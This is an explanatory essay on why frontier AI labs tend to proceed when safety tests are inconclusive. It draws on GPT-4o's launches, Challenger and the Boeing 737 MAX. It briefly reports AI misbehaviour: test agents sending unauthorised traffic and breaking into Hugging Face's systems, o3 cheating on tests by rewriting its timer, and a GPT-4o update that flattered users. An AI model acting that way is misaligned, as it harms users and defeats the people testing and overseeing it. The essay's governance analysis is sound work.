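# How commercial and contractual commitments make frontier AI labs proceed by default

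## What it means to proceed by default

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, its staff and sometimes outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for unintended behaviour. These tests do not always settle whether the model is safe enough. A lab has a *default to proceed* if, when the tests are inconclusive, work or release continues unless someone acts to stop it. Launch dates, contracts, investors' expectations and staff shareholdings affect how likely anyone is to act.

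### A release on the 1st

A hypothetical lab plans to release a model on the 1st of the month. The chief executive approved the date six weeks earlier. Relying on that approval, the engineers scheduled the rollout, the sales team told customers the date, and the finance team rented chips to serve the model from that morning.

On the 28th the evaluators report on whether the model can break into well-defended software. It failed most attempts but came close on several, and they ran out of time to test whether better prompting would have made it succeed. They ask for ten more days, but they have no power to halt anything. The chief executive reasonably asks whether the result shows that the model is dangerous. It doesn't, so she asks for a fuller summary. She has it by the 30th, but two of the people who should discuss it are travelling, so her office moves the meeting to the 2nd. On the 1st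 the engineers start the rollout, because they already have approval and nobody has withdrawn it.

Nobody in this story judged the risk acceptable. The only decision that counted came six weeks before the evidence. If the engineers had needed a signature dated after the evaluators' report to start the rollout, the model would not have been released on the 1st, even with the same late summary, the same absent colleagues, and nobody being any more careful.

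The same launch could have happened on the same morning in two other ways. The chief executive might read the report on the 29th, weigh the near misses against the planned safeguards, and make a considered decision that the risk is acceptable. Or she might think the ten days sensible but decide under pressure to approve the launch anyway, because customers have the date. Customers and journalists would see the same product page in each case. The cases can also overlap in practice, since an executive who lets a meeting slip because she expects to dislike its outcome has arguably made a decision.

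A real case near the no-decision end comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, its engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers did not grasp the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July, the same month that agents in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until the audit, nobody could decide how to respond to the warning because nobody had recognised it as one.

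### Authority to stop, and conditions for restarting

*Stop authority* is the power to halt work or a release without anyone else's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing a concern. They compare stop authority to a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, regardless of who has the better argument. In the invented lab, only the chief executive has this authority, and the evaluators can only try to get her attention.

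A lab that has the technical means to stop still needs someone to give the command. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that cuts off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop command. But people who have both the means and the authority to stop something may not use them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates this with an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026, when a man lay caught in an escalator while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could lawfully have pressed the marked stop button, and none did. The hazard was visible and a rider would have lost nothing by pressing the button. An executive looking at an ambiguous test score has less clear evidence of a hazard and much more to lose by stopping.

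A *restart condition* is what must be true before paused work resumes. If a pause has an end date but no restart condition, work resumes by default on that date unless someone acts again. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven had binding requirements to stop and none fully specified when operation may resume. The labs' own conditions can be loose, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the one it set. When it put off training its next model until January 2027, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

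### Training, internal use, release

A *pause* is a deliberate stop to training, internal use or release, and a lab can stop one of these while continuing the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into similar stages: research in closed-off computing environments, then practical use by employees, then availability to outsiders, with a safety review before each advance.

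Anthropic had a hold of each kind in November 2026, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, paused the general release of new advanced models, and set a fourteen-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. The wait restricts internal use only in part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes it as covering research meant to make later models more capable, so other work can continue in that time. Anthropic meanwhile kept selling the models it had already released.

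In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to keep training from the same base model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

These differences matter because a lab's rules may cover some stages better than others. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, apply to models it has deployed externally. They cover internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Hearing that a lab has "paused" is therefore not very informative without knowing which stage it paused.

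### Five sources of momentum

*Momentum* is the combined effect of earlier dates, contracts, spending and expectations that makes stopping costlier than continuing. It has five main sources.

Many teams plan around a launch date, so only someone who wants to move it has to explain why. Customers build their own products on a model or sign contracts for access to it, so a delay or withdrawal disrupts their plans and may put the lab in breach. Labs also reserve computing capacity well ahead, sometimes under a *take-or-pay contract*, which requires them to pay whether or not they use it. Investors have paid a price that assumes growth, and some provide *conditional funding*, which they pay out only if the company meets stated milestones or deadlines. Staff own shares in the company, and while it remains private they may be able to sell them only in a *tender offer*, an organised sale to investors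 that a crisis could prevent.

Dates and customers matter most on one particular day, whereas compute, investors and staff shares add to the cost of each further day of delay. Money already spent should in principle not affect the decision, but people tend to invest more in a course of action because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Competition from rivals increases all five pressures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 essay, in which he calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

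Rosenbacke and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that the capital behind the labs will not let them slow down. In the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before listing its shares, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month. It then completed the largest share offering on record. WPXI reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day in November when Amodei publicised the delay. That rise is weak evidence about what investors think of pauses because, as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*, index funds had to buy the stock that day. But it does suggest that a lab can sometimes stop, even though commercial momentum makes stopping harder.

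### Who has to prove what

How much momentum matters depends on who carries the burden of proof. One lab might follow the rule "ship unless shown unsafe" and another "hold unless shown safe". Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%. The first lab holds a release only if that chance exceeds, say, 50%, so it ships. The second ships only if the chance is below, say, 1%, so it holds. The labs make different decisions only when the estimate falls between those thresholds, as it does when the evidence is inconclusive.

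The rule also determines the effect of a rushed test. An evaluation that ends too early to find anything allows release under "ship unless shown unsafe" but blocks it under "hold unless shown safe". Under the second rule, the people who want to ship therefore have a reason to pay for better testing. Neither rule accounts for how bad the harm would be, which a considered decision would have to do.

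Published policies have tended to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on criteria including whether they had made a *pause commitment*, a published statement that the lab will stop development under named conditions until its safeguards suffice. These commitments were mostly missing or vague. The best four companies scored 50% on this criterion and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Someone has to establish the risk first, and even then xAI has not committed to a shutdown.

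OpenAI has since moved towards the opposite rule, at least in its publications. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. In November its leaders proposed that every lab should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a set capability threshold, but did not say who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

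Nobody can show that a model is completely safe, so a lab that took "hold unless shown safe" literally would never release anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that a lab specify the review before it starts, so that checking can finish even if the lab doesn't fully understand the model. "Shown safe" then means "passed the review we fixed in advance", which is a weaker standard, and they concede that a review finished on time can still be wrong. The approach also depends on the lab not changing its *release gate*, the check that a model must pass before it ships, in the final week. If managers can redefine a pass at that point, the lab is back to shipping unless someone objects.

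### Four questions for any case

Four questions establish how strongly a lab's arrangements favour proceeding.

1. What happens if nobody decides by the date?
2. Who must act to stop it?
3. What does each day of stopping cost?
4. Who bears that cost?

In the invented lab, the model ships if nobody decides, and only the chief executive can stop it. For each day of delay, the lab pays rent on idle chips, loses some goodwill among customers and gives up a day of its lead over rivals. The lab and its shareholders bear most of this burden. Whoever called the halt also bears a less visible part, because they must defend it to colleagues. If the model turns out to be dangerous, much of the harm falls on people outside the company, who had no part in the choice.

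The answers depend on the arrangement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any worried member of staff could trigger a first halt, that longer halts would need more senior approval, and that training would resume only after a safety case. This completely changes the answer to the second question. The answer to the third stays the same, since the chips cost the same whoever stops the work. The fourth would still need attention. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker may stop the assembly line and nobody may punish them for it.

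### What outsiders can know

The answers to these questions mostly lie inside companies. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei has conceded that the company still chooses "what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside assessors working within the labs can provide only some of the answers. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host four such groups. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined (terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal messages (reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;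 researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. These restrictions matter because conversations and messages are where an assessor would learn whether somebody ruled on a warning three days before a launch.

Even dates are hard to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run. But the same post mentions that the prospectus also records the delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. For that reason, prospectuses, signed contracts, sworn testimony and official inquiries deserve more weight than company announcements. A complaint in a lawsuit is weaker evidence until a court has tested it. One untested example is California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead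 of safety, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Proceeding can also be a reasoned choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a full stop to AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His commercial interest in this conclusion is a reason to examine the argument, but does not prove that he is insincere. However, the argument concerns whether to build frontier AI at all, so it is not evidence that anyone weighed a particular evaluation before a particular launch. The best evidence for that would be a record from before the launch, naming the person who decided and the objections they had heard. Without one, an outsider usually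 cannot tell whether someone made the decision quietly or nobody made it. Heavy momentum around the launch date is grounds for suspecting pressure but does not prove it.

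## GPT-4o's launch date in 2024 and its unresolved warning in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the standard model behind ChatGPT for more than a year, on 13 May 2024. The company's leaders had set the launch date before safety testing began, and the testers had to fit their work into the time left. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model although some of its own testers were uneasy about the change, then withdrew the update within days. The company had announced no date for that update, so comparing the two launches helps separate the effect of a deadline from other reasons for going ahead.

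### One week of tests in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing whether a new model could contribute to catastrophes such as a biological attack. According to a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, also carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had scheduled the launch for May. In April, a member of the preparedness team realised that testing time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could begin as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises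 OpenAI's leaders on the results, that there would be little time to analyse them.

Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate GPT-4o's launch. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from colleagues. People familiar with the matter, however, told Fortune (2024) that the evaluations took nine days.

One employee told the *Post* that "we basically failed at the process". A preparedness team representative said the week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and did not want to repeat it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) reports that OpenAI later said it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk under the framework and judged it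 safe to deploy.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The employees whom the *Post* quoted were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. They did not claim that GPT-4o had failed a test, and many staff had expected it to pass.

The single week also covers only part of the testing. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024. That period began about two months before the launch and ended more than a month after it. Some of the later work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety testing, so it does not prove that the company released anything before checking it.

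Plaintiffs suing OpenAI make more serious allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the deadline to compete with Google, making proper testing impossible (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team. If this is true, he heard an objection and rejected it, which is worse than setting a tight schedule. So far these are only allegations. The complaint also quotes the remark about the launch party, but the *Post* had already published it, so the quotation is not independent evidence.

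The fallback plan suggests that some version of GPT-4o would have gone out if nobody had decided by the launch date. The plan was a real safeguard, because a bad result could have changed which model the public received. But as the *Post* described it, the plan did not include an option to release nothing. It also covered only alarming results. An ambiguous result would have gone to advisers with little time to interpret it, and then to the leaders who had set the date. Only those leaders could have changed the date, since the testers and the Safety Advisory Group were advisory.

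Nobody has published what each day of delay would have cost OpenAI. Keeping the launch date put some of the burden on the testers. Safety testing comes last, so every day the engineers run late shortens it by a day unless someone moves the launch. If the tests had missed a danger, users and other outsiders would have borne most of the harm.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o before releasing it, so it did make a decision to launch, though apparently under pressure. No public evidence shows that another month of testing would have changed the rating.

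### From months to days

Complaints about rushed releases continued after OpenAI promised to allow more time. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that employees also thought the company had released its next major model, o1, too early. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a more capable successor, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources were eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

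One of the newspaper's sources said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, a detail that Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats. A week-long test would have ended long before then. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation works well for dangers that testers already know how to measure, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but it would help less with GPT-4's late discoveries if testers made them by exploring the model without knowing what to look for.

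The *Financial Times* also raised two problems that more testing time alone would not solve. OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous a model becomes when someone trains it further on specialist material, for example in biology, but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also sometimes tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions that its engineers were still changing, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, that no required standard existed for the extra training, and that it was open about its methods.

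Labs test checkpoints partly to work within a fixed launch date. Giving outsiders an early version allows them more time to test without delaying the launch, but their findings then apply to a model that may differ from the one released. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5 for this kind of testing.

Some testers had more than days. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing o3 before its release, according to The Decoder. It found that the model tried to cheat in about 1–2% of its test attempts, in one case by rewriting the clock that timed it. The eight accounts show that some testers had very little time, but they do not establish an average, and the six months for GPT-4 may be an unusually generous baseline. If the accounts are accurate, though, OpenAI's 2024 promise had not led to much more testing time by the following spring.

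It is even harder to tell how long other labs test. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that sets out a model's abilities, limits and test results, although it had promised governments that it would publish such information. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. It later published a card, which an AI governance expert called meagre (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. A missing report does not prove that testing was short, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Academic work has not filled the gap. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls the shrinking of review time "temporal compression", but it relies on public documents and does not measure testing periods.

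### The update that "felt" off

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company published a detailed post-mortem the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

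The fault began in training, where OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. For this update, its engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People often rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting flattery.

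The update then passed OpenAI's numerical tests. It did well on "offline" evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions without live users, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who received the new version with everyone else's. The engineers had A/B tested several candidates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

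OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve updates measured it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users seeking help to do harm. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests.

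OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains in its post-mortem that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. If the people deciding had seen it, they overrode a specific warning about behaviour that OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged.

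OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' judgement alone, but launched it because the trial users had liked it. The company now calls this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it softened the effect by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days.

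The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### A launch without a deadline

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had already passed every check that could block it, so the remaining decision was whether to withhold it. This put the burden of proof on the testers, who could object but evidently could not stop the launch. Anyone who did stop it would have had to overrule good results because of a feeling. Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch in 1986 faced a similar difficulty.

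A delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The company expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so waiting another week would have broken no public promise. OpenAI would have given up a week of technical improvements and higher usage. The harm from launching fell on users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases stretch well beyond five days in April, so they show how serious sycophancy can be but don't measure the effect of this update.

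More testing time in April 2025 would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently. The engineers had trained the model partly on what users liked, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked it. A model that flatters people can do well in both, so another week of the same trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the model was sycophantic. A later launch date was the obvious remedy in May 2024, when the known complaint was that the tests got too little time and attention. In April 2025 OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy or, failing that, a rule that let the testers' judgement count without one.

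Still, it's easy to see with hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI has not published how often such misgivings come to nothing, and if any vague unease could block an update, the tastes of a few employees would decide what hundreds of millions of people use. But with no date to meet, the company could have delayed the update for a few days instead of abandoning it. Testers could have collected the conversations that bothered them, and the company could then have checked how often the new version behaved that way compared with the old one. This would have been an easy way to find out whether their unease pointed to a real problem.

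Commercial pressure probably did affect the outcome, though not through a deadline. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among its staff. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If a company already counts returning users as evidence that a model is good, commercial interests can influence a launch without anyone arguing for revenue. That can happen even when the launch is a considered decision, which is how OpenAI described this one, although only after the public complaints.

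### The new launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It would treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

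Of these changes, requiring explicit approval matters most to the default to proceed. An update should no longer launch just because it passed the numerical tests and nobody argued strongly enough against it. The promise also shifts some of the burden of proof, since testers' concerns can now block a launch without numbers to support them. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a concern must be or who has the final say, so managers could still consider the testers' concerns and launch anyway.

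OpenAI's models appear to have improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in October. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. If users liked an update but testers thought it felt wrong, holding it back would have made that target harder to reach.

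## The Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX contract

Most of what outsiders know about the two GPT-4o launches comes from OpenAI's own statements and from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Official inquiries into the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters questioned the people responsible and obtained their charts, emails and contract terms. Outsiders have seldom had that kind of access to an AI lab, so these older cases show in more detail how a safety warning fails to stop a plan that everyone expects to go ahead.

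### The night before the launch

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. It exploded 73 seconds later, killing everyone aboard (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

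The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. According to the Online Ethics Center, the commission learned of the crucial teleconference from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager.

NASA had called off the launch on the 27th because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. That afternoon Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first seal in two joints. The engineers feared that colder rubber would take longer to close the gap in a joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold seals to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

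In a teleconference that began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

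The NASA managers also made a technical argument that cold was not the only possible cause of such leaks, because gas had blown past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when they asked him to. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986).

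Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the danger again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. The most senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. They told NASA that the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

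Four senior officials with the final say on the launch told the Commission's chairman that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. One of them, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

Thiokol's managers therefore came close to having the authority to stop the launch, since Hardy would not have overruled them, but they gave it up. The Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", so they made their decision under pressure. The senior officials above Marshall made no decision about the cold seals because they approved the launch without knowing about the problem.

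### Proving that the seals would fail

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had moved. Until then, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it absolutely. Boisjoly described the same reversal. In the terms used earlier, NASA's procedure changed from "hold unless shown safe" to "ship unless shown unsafe" during one telephone call. Nobody rewrote a rule, and Lund said he recognised the change only several days after the meeting.

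Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, saw that this standard was impossible to meet. He pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six seals did not fail on the actual flight, so a "proof" that cold seals fail would have been wrong about five of the six. The engineers were right about the danger because one failure was enough to destroy the shuttle.

Mulloy's worry about April is worth considering, since a 53°F limit would have restricted every winter launch. But Thiokol's first suggestion that evening was to wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was considering the effects of a permanent rule when the immediate question was whether to fly on one unusually cold morning. NASA could have postponed that flight and debated the general limit later.

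### Schedule pressure or gradual acceptance

Schedule pressure alone probably does not explain why managers launched Challenger. Boisjoly believed that they were under a lot of pressure to launch, and Mulloy's remark about April fits that. But NASA had called off a launch that same day because of wind, which managers determined to keep to the schedule at any cost would hardly have done. NASA had an accepted limit for crosswinds but none for the temperature of the seals.

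In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the "normalization of deviance". When engineers first found unexpected damage to the seals, they analysed it, concluded there was enough margin, and flew again. The shuttle came back safely, so similar damage on the next flight seemed normal, and slightly worse damage seemed tolerable. On this account, people following their organisation's procedures came to accept a risk they would have rejected at the start, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

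Much of the evidence gathered by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident supports Vaughan. In July 1985, after a seal failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without his superiors knowing. The booster project stopped classifying seal erosion as an anomaly, which kept it out of the system for reporting problems upwards. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying in warmer weather.

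Gradual acceptance explains Marshall's confidence well, but it explains less convincingly why Thiokol's managers reversed their position in half an hour, because their engineers had argued that this launch fell outside the conditions everyone had learned to accept. The managers did have a technical reason, since tests had shown that a seal could still work with large pieces cut out of it, and Mason said that NASA's comments made little difference to him. The Commission heard this and still concluded that Thiokol was accommodating its customer. Both accounts are probably partly right, with years of acceptance making the engineers' warning look weak and the customer's displeasure making it risky to defend.

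The two explanations imply different remedies. A more relaxed schedule would reduce the pressure on managers, but it would not make them re-examine damage they already considered normal. For that, NASA needed a damage limit that engineers had set before the successful flights began, and a rule that every waiver go to top management.

### A million dollars per aircraft

Commercial pressure on Boeing built up over years, and part of it was written into a contract. The 737 MAX was an updated version of the 737 NG, which airlines already flew. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and the crews could not recover.

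The main source on the contract is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often prosecutorial, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, required simulator training or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the training costs beyond ten hours.

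In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft. Boeing therefore risked having to pay $200 million on the firm orders, or $391 million if Southwest took up every option, plus the training costs. The rebate was about 1% of the price of an aircraft, based on an order Lion Air placed in November 2011. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later suffered the first crash, ordered 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, or about $96 million each.

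Boeing's wider promise to airlines, that NG pilots could fly the MAX after a short computer course, probably mattered more than the rebate. As late as January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, so a simulator requirement could have left new aircraft idle until pilots were trained. Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, told the committee that if Boeing had failed to avoid the requirement, compensating airlines would have been the "larger impact".

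### How the promise shaped the aircraft

Boeing turned the promise into what its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, called a "design objective." The objective was for the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which involves no simulator. From then on, engineers had to consider whether each new feature might put it at risk.

In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that can be compared with the sensors' readings. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also played down the MCAS software. In June 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

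Boeing already had evidence that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

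In July 2014, while the FAA was still questioning the idea, Boeing publicly announced that NG pilots would need no simulator course, a promise it had already made to individual customers. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That August, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

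The contract's effect is harder to establish. Leverkuhn and Teal said they took no part in the negotiations with Southwest and were largely unaware of the contract. If so, they could not have been weighing the rebate when they made design decisions. But they did not need to know about the contract to work toward the same commercial aim, because they had been given that aim as an engineering requirement. Boeing would owe Southwest the rebate if it broke a promise it was also making to other airlines, so it might well have designed the MAX the same way without the contract. Simulator training would also have helped only if it had covered MCAS failures. It is therefore safer to say that the contract reinforced the no-simulator goal than that it caused the crashes.

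### Escalation of commitment

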